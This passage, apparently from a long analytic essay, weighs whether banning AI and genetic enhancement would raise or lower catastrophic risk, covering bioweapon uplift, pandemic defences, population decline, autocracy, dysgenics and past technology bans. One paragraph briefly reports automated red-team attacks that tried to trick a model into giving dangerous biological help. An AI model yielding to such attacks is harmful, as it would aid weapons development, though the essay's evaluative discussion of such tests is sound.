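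The first of those numbers, the 0.3% median, is odd because o3 had already matched the virologists by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey. Experts in the earlier survey thought this would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. Yet the new median was the same as the old baseline, even though it covered a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys asked different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, forecasters may react more strongly to AI progress they are told to imagine than to progress that has happened, which is a reason to be suspicious of the fivefold figure.

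### Newer models

The models in the trial were more than a year old by October 2026. Evidence about their successors' capabilities comes mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic distinguishes between help with making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and help with making novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. A month later, Anthropic again assumed CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities for Claude Opus 5. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited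 help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

These are a company's judgements of its own products, and they concern different people from the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. A well-funded group can hire trained biologists, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. In a written planning exercise for an earlier 2026 model, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, though no plan was fully workable. We therefore can't tell from the trial of novices how much AI helps the people most likely to succeed.

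Safeguards reduce the danger from models that stay on a company's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers tried to trick the model into giving dangerous help, some of it biological. Astra refused at high rates even without the extra filters OpenAI normally runs. Because the tests measured refusals, they are weak evidence of how much the model knows. Refusals also don't protect anyone if an attacker can get a similar model with the safeguards removed.

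### What a ban would change

A ban that began in late 2026 would not eliminate these models, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained system itself, could keep using it. The ban would help mostly by preventing more capable successors.

The risk would also depend on what the ban covered. Peppin and colleagues considered both chatbots and specialised AI tools that help design biological molecules. Most of these specialised tools need far less compute than GPT-4 did, so a ban on only the largest models would leave them legal. It would also allow many of the tools that help defenders, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

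General models help defenders too. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that the ability to reason about biological data or guide an experiment serves medicine as well as weapons. AI could propose vaccines and drugs, or search sequencing data for unknown viruses. How much this would help in an emergency depends on where the delays are. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months later, after companies had tested and manufactured them, so faster design would have saved almost no time.

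Over the next decade or so, a ban on the largest models would probably lower pandemic risk somewhat, though nobody can say confidently by how much. Over a century, the loss from a ban could be much greater, because the world would also give up any defences a superintelligence could invent and build. Alexander's argument depends on that longer period. The 0.3% baseline is a reasonable starting point for a world without AI, but it applies to 2028, and the risk would keep rising after that as cheap DNA and skill spread, unless defences kept up.

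### Defences that need no gameboard-flipping technology

A world that gave up both AI and genetic enhancement could still use several existing defences against engineered pandemics. Governments could also restrict the riskiest research, such as gain-of-function work, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. As of 2026, all these defences are in use somewhere, but none is widespread enough to stop a fast-moving pandemic.

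Synthesis screening means that a company selling DNA checks its customers and compares their orders with known dangerous sequences. In the 2025 survey, experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if major economies also required screening and AI companies kept their models closed and hard to trick. The survey doesn't show how much of that fall comes from screening alone, the only one of these measures that would matter in a world without AI. Members of an industry consortium have screened voluntarily since 2009, but their competitors don't have to. The United States drew up a rule in 2024 that would have made federally funded researchers buy only from firms that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

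Surveillance is meant to catch an outbreak early. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater programme since 2020 and collects samples from more than a thousand sites. Most of its tests detect only particular known viruses, so they could miss an engineered one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for, but it costs more, and only small programmes do it routinely. Early detection matters most for a virus that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill, because people won't wear masks to protect themselves from an outbreak they don't know about.

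Masks and germicidal light work against almost any airborne pathogen, including those no vaccine covers. Reusable elastomeric respirators, the rubber masks common in industry, protect far better than surgical masks and last for years. A government could buy them for essential workers now, but hospitals still rely mostly on disposable ones. Far-ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in the air of an occupied room and barely penetrate human skin. Companies already sell them, but few buildings have them, and researchers are still studying the ozone they produce and the effects of long exposure.

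Vaccines are the slowest of these defences and the most heavily funded. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, about a third of the time it took for Covid-19. Meeting that goal depends on preparing vaccine designs, trial sites and factories in advance. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled almost $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready soonest in 2020.

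## Would a world without such technologies stagnate or decline?

If bioweapons account for only about a quarter of the yearly risk behind Alexander's 50% forecast, much of the rest has to come from the slower dangers he lists: stagnation, collapsing birth rates, rising totalitarianism and genetic decline. For his forecast to hold, these would have to cause a global decline like that of Venezuela, whose economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021. An end to growth alone would be far less severe.

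Alexander linked to several pieces in support of these dangers. When he reposted his Astral Codex Ten essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter David Mathers went through the links and thought that none came close to supporting a forecast of collapse. One described technological progress slowing, not reversing. Another described cost disease, in which services such as teaching get more expensive as other industries become more productive, but this has happened throughout two centuries of growth. Mathers's criticism seems fair, but some of the dangers have better evidence than Alexander cited.

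### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Birth rates are a worry because, in many modern models of economic growth, lasting growth depends on new ideas, and ideas come from people. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so when a larger population discovers more ideas, each person becomes richer. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asked what happens in these models if the population shrinks.

In his simplest version, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the population, and income per person rises with the stock. A constant population therefore gets richer at a steady rate forever. But if the population shrinks by a fixed proportion η each year, fewer people add to the stock each year, growth fades, and income per person levels off at

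y* = y₀ · exp(g/η)

where y₀ is income today and g is today's growth rate. If growth is 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, income ends up about 2.7 times as high as it is now. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. Living standards stop rising, and the number of people enjoying them dwindles towards zero.

That version assumes that a given number of people always achieve the same percentage improvement. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that it was false. For example, chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

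In Jones's second version, which allows for this, the stock of ideas A grows at a rate proportional to N^k · A^(−β). Here N is the population, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The results of Bloom and his co-authors fit either β = 3 with k = 1, or β = 2 with k = ¾. The table applies Jones's formulas to a population that starts shrinking by 1% a year when growth is 1% a year.

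| Assumption about ideas | Income per person after 100 years | Final income per person |
|---|---|---|
| No harder to find as knowledge grows | 1.88 times today's | 2.72 times today's |
| Harder to find (β = 2, k = ¾) | 1.55 times today's | 1.91 times today's |
| Harder to find (β = 3, k = 1) | 1.43 times today's | 1.59 times today's |

Even in the most pessimistic row, people a century from now are more than 40% richer than people today. This is stagnation, and it would be a great disappointment after two centuries of rapid growth, but nobody in the model becomes poorer.

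Jones's model leaves out the loss of knowledge and the ageing of the population, both of which could make the outcome worse. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking world would eventually fall. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that the people of Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years but doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole. Ageing could make things worse because a shrinking population has more pensioners for each worker.

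Growth might slow even if the population held steady. In another paper, Jones divided US growth since the 1950s into lasting and temporary sources. According to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth came from temporary ones. More schooling is one example, since average years of education can't rise forever. But Jones also saw a large pool of talent that research has barely used, in China and India and among women everywhere. Drawing on it could keep the number of researchers rising for decades after the population peaks.

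### When the population might shrink

According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the world's population will probably rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women had 2.3 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. The replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1 in countries where few children die. These are still the UN's latest projections because budget cuts delayed the next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

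The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the decline will come much sooner. They conclude that humanity is probably below replacement already, according to the abstract of their August 2026 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They separated the fertility trends of 236 countries since 1950 into a shared part and a country-specific part, and found that 219 of the country-specific trends point downwards and none is levelling off. Aris (2026) explains in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they put the global replacement level nearer 2.2 births per woman, because more children die in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

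Suppose they are right and the population then falls by 1% a year. By 2126 it would be about 4.5 billion, roughly the number alive in 1980. A world of that size can support universities, chip factories and vaccine research. The UN instead projects more people in 2100 than there are now. Within Alexander's hundred years, falling birth rates could slow growth a great deal but are unlikely to cause a collapse.

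Some researchers doubt that low fertility is bad for the economy. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) lists risks to innovation and social safety nets, but also possible gains, since more of the population might work and countries could redirect money they now spend on raising children. In *Experts*, written for an advocacy group that favours smaller populations, Nater (2026) reports that the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and the economist Adair Turner also expect benefits. These benefits could easily outweigh the costs for a few decades, but they don't resolve Jones's concern about the supply of ideas over centuries.

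Over that longer period, a shrinking population could become dangerous in itself. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction, because a disaster that a large one would survive could kill everyone. A population shrinking by 1% a year takes about 230 years to fall from 10 billion to 1 billion, and another 230 to reach 100 million.

### Why standing still might be dangerous

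A civilisation can be comfortable and still be in danger if it stagnates after learning to make terrible weapons but before learning to defend against them. The philosopher William MacAskill made this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope. The climb is risky, but a climber who stops halfway will eventually tire and fall, so the only way to be safe is to reach the top.

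Stagnation prolongs exposure to the state risk described in earlier sections. Alexander's 50% estimate implies a risk of 0.69% a year, and at that rate a civilisation has a one-in-eight chance of lasting three centuries. The risk is much smaller under lower estimates. If engineered pandemics were the only danger and Ord's estimate of one in thirty per century were correct, the risk over three centuries would be just under 10%.

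Stagnation would also slow the invention of new weapons or, in Bostrom's terms, people would draw fewer balls from the urn, including fewer black ones. Someone who believes that most of the danger lies in future inventions might welcome this, but someone who believes that existing knowledge is dangerous enough should fear stagnation. For pandemics, the spread of cheap DNA and laboratory skill supports the second view, because that spread needs no new discovery.

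### Authoritarian drift

When democracies fail now, it is usually because elected leaders take control of the courts, the press and the electoral authorities. After that, nobody can easily remove those leaders or correct their mistakes. The V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to score each country's institutions, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. About 72% of people lived in an autocracy, the highest share since 1978. 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 were becoming more democratic.

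But anyone who extrapolated from 1978 would have been badly wrong, because dictatorships fell in Latin America, East Asia and the Soviet bloc over the next two decades. Autocracy doesn't always bring poverty either. Mathers pointed out that the Soviet and Chinese economies both grew for long periods while their governments suppressed dissent. Venezuela shows how much an autocracy can damage an economy, but it isn't a typical case.

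The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case, a totalitarian government that lasts for many centuries, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Earlier totalitarian regimes had two weaknesses. Their leaders eventually died, and successors such as Khrushchev and Gorbachev loosened the system. Their people could also see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no richer neighbours, and new technology might solve the succession problem, for instance by greatly extending the ruler's life. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that adds very little to Alexander's 50% for the next century.

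Caplan's reasons also complicate the argument against a ban. He worried that a regime could use genetic engineering to make people more docile, and a ban on genetic enhancement might prevent that. AI could help a dictator even more. Quintin Pope, a participant in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten covered, thought AI's greatest danger was centralised power, because AIs might be more loyal subordinates than people are. Banning AI could therefore make lasting tyranny less likely, unless enforcing the ban led to the "permanent tyranny" that Nora Belrose feared in *AI pause will likely backfire*.

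Matthew Barnett saw a tension between two of Alexander's views. Alexander called it silly to worry that an AI treaty would lead to world dictatorship, yet he predicted rising totalitarianism if AI never came. Barnett thought this prediction was about as far-fetched as a worldwide ban on AI, and saw little sense in taking only one of them seriously. Alexander's two views are compatible, since many separate countries could become dictatorships without a world government. But he gave no reason to think this drift would continue for a century.

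### The claim of genetic decline

Dysgenics, Alexander's word for genetic decline, has an ugly history. It is the counterpart of eugenics, the scientist Francis Galton's 1883 term for improving humanity through selective breeding. Eugenicists used the fear of decline to justify compulsory sterilisation. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and later murdered disabled people.

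The early forecasts of decline were also wrong. In the 1930s the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted that British intelligence would soon fall, because children from large families scored lower on tests. When he tested ten-year-olds in Leicester again thirteen years later, the average had risen slightly. Scores in many countries rose by about three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend now called the Flynn effect.

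Geneticists can now look for the change in DNA. In a 2017 study of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, Augustine Kong and colleagues gave each person a score that added up many genetic variants associated with more schooling. People with higher scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later, and the average score fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. The researchers estimated that this would lower average IQ by about 0.04 points a decade. Because the score captured only part of the genetic influence, they thought the true figure might be as high as 0.3.

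Over a century, that comes to a fall of 0.4 to 3 IQ points. A three-point fall would not be trivial. If IQ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, the share of people above 145 would drop by about half, and some of those people do important research. But three points is the top of the range for one country, and it assumes that the same pattern of births continues for a hundred years. In the twentieth century, environmental changes raised scores ten times as fast as this would lower them. Mathers noted that Alexander's own essay had predicted only a very small fall.

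Test scores have recently fallen in several rich countries. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested whether less able parents having more children could explain the decline, using the scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, whom the army had examined as conscripts. Scores rose until the cohorts of the mid-1970s and then fell. If this explanation were right, the decline would appear when comparing different families but not when comparing brothers, who have the same parents. But the differences between older and younger brothers reproduced both the rise and the fall, so the cause must be something that changed within families over time, such as schooling or the way children spend their leisure.

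Genetic decline is the weakest item on Alexander's list. The effect in Iceland seems to be real, but it is too small and slow to cause a crisis in a few generations.

### Could the world muddle along?

Soon after Alexander's essay appeared, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged the assumption that stopping AI would lead to death or dystopia. It quoted four people who had suggested something like this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the alternative to making AI go well was to wait for an asteroid to hit. Alexander had given his 50% estimate, and Belrose and Barnett both thought that a lasting ban would require something close to a global police state.

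The author asked readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not both start and finish a new nuclear power plant until 2023. The listener would probably have guessed that something terrible was coming. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear power would supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener might have thought that only a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state could prevent that. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build. Nuclear power stayed at about a fifth of the electricity supply, and growth continued in other industries. The author conceded that the regulations probably slowed the US economy, but not catastrophically.

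On this view, people who expect AI to transform everything make the same mistake as the listener in assuming that only a disaster could prevent something so important. The author thought it more likely that regulation would stifle one field while the rest of society carried on. People in the San Francisco Bay Area may underrate this possibility because software dominates their local economy, much as people in Detroit in 1950 might have overrated cars. The information sector, which includes traditional media, makes up only about 5.5% of US output. Fusion power and space settlement could still advance without AI.

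The author agreed that biosecurity, slow growth and threats to democracy are real problems, but didn't think they added up to anywhere near a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century. Politics has gone badly in most countries over the last decade but wonderfully over the last hundred years, and a forecast for the next hundred should take both periods into account. The typical person in 2123 would probably be much richer than today even without AI. The author therefore thought it would be wrong to accept Alexander's 20% risk of extinction to escape these problems. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid impact, the threat Altman raised, at about one in a million per century.

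The reply persuasively distinguishes a disappointing future from a disastrous one. Jones's model supports this distinction, since people in it are richer after a century of population decline than they are now. The nuclear comparison is less convincing as a guide to growth. The world's population nearly doubled between 1978 and 2023, and the number of researchers grew even faster, so other fields had plenty of new people to make up for the loss of one field, which they would not have if the population were shrinking. Nuclear power also produces electricity, which coal and gas can supply too, whereas AI might do the research itself. Jones names AI as one of the few things that could keep living standards rising as the population falls.

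The reply also limited its claim to a century or so. Most of the historical bans and near-bans it cited have lasted about fifty years, which it presented as useful evidence about a hundred-year pause but much weaker evidence about a thousand-year one. MacAskill's argument about the cliff is mostly about the longer period.

### Which of these dangers could last?

A few bad generations would be terrible for the people living through them but would not count as an existential catastrophe if recovery followed. On present evidence, low fertility looks the hardest to reverse. Geruso and Spears (2026) found in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not risen again. Policies that encourage births can greatly change the yearly figures without changing that total much, for instance if parents have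 the same number of children earlier. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, yet Aris reports that its fertility rate fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025.

Jones found that delay could make the decline permanent. In another version of his model, a government can choose the birth rate that is best for everyone, counting the value of future children's ideas. If it acts early, both population and income grow forever. If it waits too long, the stock of knowledge becomes so large relative to the population that a few more ideas are worth very little, and even the best policy lets the population dwindle. In his main example, this happens once productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year. With Bloom's estimates and productivity growth starting at 1%, governments would have roughly 120 to 165 years to act if the population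 shrank by 1% a year, and longer if it shrank more slowly.

Evolution might also reverse population decline, as Jones acknowledges. Some groups have many children even in rich countries, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group made up 1% of the population and doubled each generation while everyone else shrank by a fifth, it would be about half the population after five generations. This assumes that the group's children kept to its way of life, which many might not.

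Stagnation may be easier to escape than depopulation, because one country could restart growth and others could copy it. MacAskill thought this made a very long stagnation less likely, as long as cultures remained different enough for one of them to try. Similarly, dictatorships have usually ended because free countries outside them set an example, and only a totalitarian world government would remove that example. Genetic decline of the size Kong and colleagues measured would stop or reverse if the relation between schooling and family size changed.

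These dangers matter most if they reinforce one another. In his answer to Barnett, Alexander imagined a future in which regulation slowed progress in chips and training methods so much that civilisation lost its ability to advance before anyone could train a powerful AI on a laptop. After that, nobody would need to enforce the ban. He said this future would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than a global police state.

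## What makes a technology possible to ban?

Alexander's argument needs both bans to hold, because a ban that fails after twenty years only postpones the technology. He thought genetic enhancement was easier to ban than AI, but he didn't explain what makes a technology possible to ban. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, at least while there are many independent states and the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Nielsen (2024) quotes and criticises this rule in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back several technologies over the last fifty years, and the results only partly fit the rule.

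### Scientists who stopped their own work

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Her project was an early attempt at recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. By 1973 other researchers had put animal genes into bacteria.

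In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter in *Science* asking everyone to stop two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the dangers. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would create self-copying DNA that carried genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join self-copying DNA to DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The letter had no legal force and many scientists resented it, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everybody complied.

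The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, over some loud objections, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in 1976, assigning each type of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains.

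Compliance got worse once researchers were competing to be first. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes this as a mistake. The researchers destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified carrier, and announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the breach. Stanford had already filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

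The fears turned out to be exaggerated and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can organise a short pause, but those involved wanted and expected the research to continue. Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, because more money is at stake and safety data cannot settle the moral disagreements.

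Biologists are now trying to stop mirror life before anyone creates it. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror cell would reverse both. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria might produce these molecules in bulk. But in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which work by recognising the shapes of natural molecules. They recommended that nobody create mirror life without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

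Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025. There is much more agreement about the cell than about the steps leading to it. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins for medical research, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. The 38 thought such a cell was at least a decade away, so nobody able to make one has yet had to decide whether to follow their appeal.

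### Bans that governments agreed on

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), 188 states now belong to it. The convention has no inspection system, partly because a weapons programme is hard to tell apart from ordinary biology.

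The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then broke it. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme.

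Imperiale and Casadevall point out that nobody has documented one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's fifty years. That is an achievement in limiting the use of these weapons, but the treaty's ban on developing them failed within a few years in the country where it mattered most.

No binding worldwide treaty prohibits human reproductive cloning, yet there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it, though the United States has never passed a federal ban. Negotiations for a United Nations treaty broke down because some governments also wanted to forbid the cloning of embryos for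 research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which 84 countries supported and 34 opposed.

The best-known claim to have broken the taboo on human cloning came from Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. It announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. Cloning a person would be slow and cruel. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two healthy animals from 21 surrogate mothers. Cook-Deegan, writing for the commission that advised Clinton, found it hard to imagine an urgent medical reason to clone a person, and infertile couples already have other options. A patchwork of laws has been enough for almost thirty years, mainly because very few people want to clone a person.

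### Restraint through money

In 2011 two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, and asked other funders to do the same. In December 2017 officials replaced the funding pause with a special review of risky proposals.

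The funding pause applied only to researchers who wanted government money, so it didn't restrict private or foreign research done without it. Its scope was also vague enough that scientists still argue about whether it covered some experiments. The best-known dispute is about coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the NIH partly funded through the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that a modified virus made mice sicker than expected, and the government later cut off EcoHealth's funding.

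The May 2025 executive order that told officials to rewrite the DNA screening rule also ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It paused such research in the United States until the White House had written a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, and the deadline passed in September without a new policy. The United States has now paused this research twice in eleven years, each time stopping the funding before deciding on a permanent rule.

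Nuclear power shows how much a technology can be held back without a general ban. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, has collected cases like this one. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that held back lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, because coal smoke kills people.

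Elsewhere the main obstacle was cost. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times more expensive to build. That probably blames regulation too much, because costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power. But regulation could plausibly have raised costs. Technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them, as nuclear plants did until about 1970. Rules and protests then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the higher costs discouraged further orders.

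Nielsen thinks opponents in effect banned some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. He anticipates the reply that these technologies therefore had no large commercial potential, and answers that commercial potential depends partly on public opinion. This is a good objection to Bostrom's rule. Still, developers could get around the opposition without cheating by building reactors in another country. About thirty countries have reactors today, and in 2025 Italy's government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

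### The conditions that mattered

The table compares the six cases. The ratings are rough, and an expert in one of these fields might change some of them.

| Factor | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Human cloning | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear power | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military or commercial payoff | Large, commercial | Uncertain, military | Small | Small | Large, commercial | Small so far |
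| Substitutes | Few | Nuclear weapons | IVF, donors | Safer experiments, for some questions | Coal, gas, renewables | Ordinary chemistry |
| Capable actors | Many laboratories | Many states | Many laboratories | Dozens of laboratories | Dozens of states | None yet |
| Visible inputs | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Speed of payoff | Several years | A few years | Slow | Uncertain | About a decade | Decades |
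| Moral aversion | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong in some countries | Moderate |
| Agreement among scientists | Broad, for a short pause | Broad | Broad | Poor | Poor | Broad about the cell |
| Result | Seven-month pause, then rules | No known attacks by states, large secret programme | No verified case | On-and-off limits on US funding | Stalled in some countries | Untested |

Payoff and substitutes should be considered together, because the temptation to break a ban depends on how much better the banned technology is than the best alternative. Cloning offers almost nothing that IVF doesn't. Recombinant DNA had the largest payoff with the fewest substitutes, and scientists held it back for only seven months. Nuclear power is also worth a great deal, but a country that gives it up can still get electricity from other sources.

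A fast payoff makes restraint harder. If a project would earn nothing for twenty years, a politician can cancel it without upsetting anyone who depends on it. Heritable genome editing, for instance, would take a generation to produce an adult. The insulin researchers could expect a product within a few years, and within two years of Asilomar they were cutting corners.

Visible inputs help enforce a ban only if somebody is willing to act on what they see. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, so protesters could stop individual plants. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden because its fermenters and freezers could also have belonged to a vaccine factory. Recombinant DNA work was just as easy to hide, but researchers relied on one funder and wanted to publish, so other scientists would have found out about it.

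Scientists have the most influence while a field is small. AI Impacts gives the example of geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, such as by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Climate scientists treated research on it as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. A norm that depends on a few respected people can disappear that quickly. The case of cloning suggests that moral disgust among the public lasts longer, but it is harder to create on purpose.

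The number of capable actors matters most when a single breach would be enough for disaster. Suppose ten laboratories or states could each break a ban, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that the ban lasts fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If each actor's yearly chance is 0.1%, the ban's chance of lasting rises to 61%. Bostrom contrasted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where a little smuggling does little harm, with self-replicating nanobots, where one escape could be fatal. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger everybody. A ban on such an AI would therefore fail if it were only as successful as the ban on biological weapons.

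### Grace and Maas on technologies left alone

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, rejected the view that nobody can stop technological progress, which leads some people to think the search for conditions is misguided. She replied that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, was writing for people who feared AI but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She listed valuable technologies that people had pursued much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and human cloning. She also noted that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s.

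She also thought that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Coordination doesn't always require a treaty, either. People avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street because others would find it odd. And if building a machine would kill its builders, persuading them of this matters more than policing them, because once they understand it they have no reason to want the machine.

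Grace's list is good evidence that restraint is common. It is weaker evidence about bans, since she counted any technology that developed drastically slower than it might have, including fracking and genetically modified crops, which are huge industries in the United States. The argument about self-interest also works only if the builders agree that the machine is deadly. At odds like Alexander's one in five, plenty of people would take that risk for a large enough reward.

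Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, surveyed history more broadly in a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law. He used "restraint" to mean indefinitely holding off on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. The Soviet Union abandoned OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

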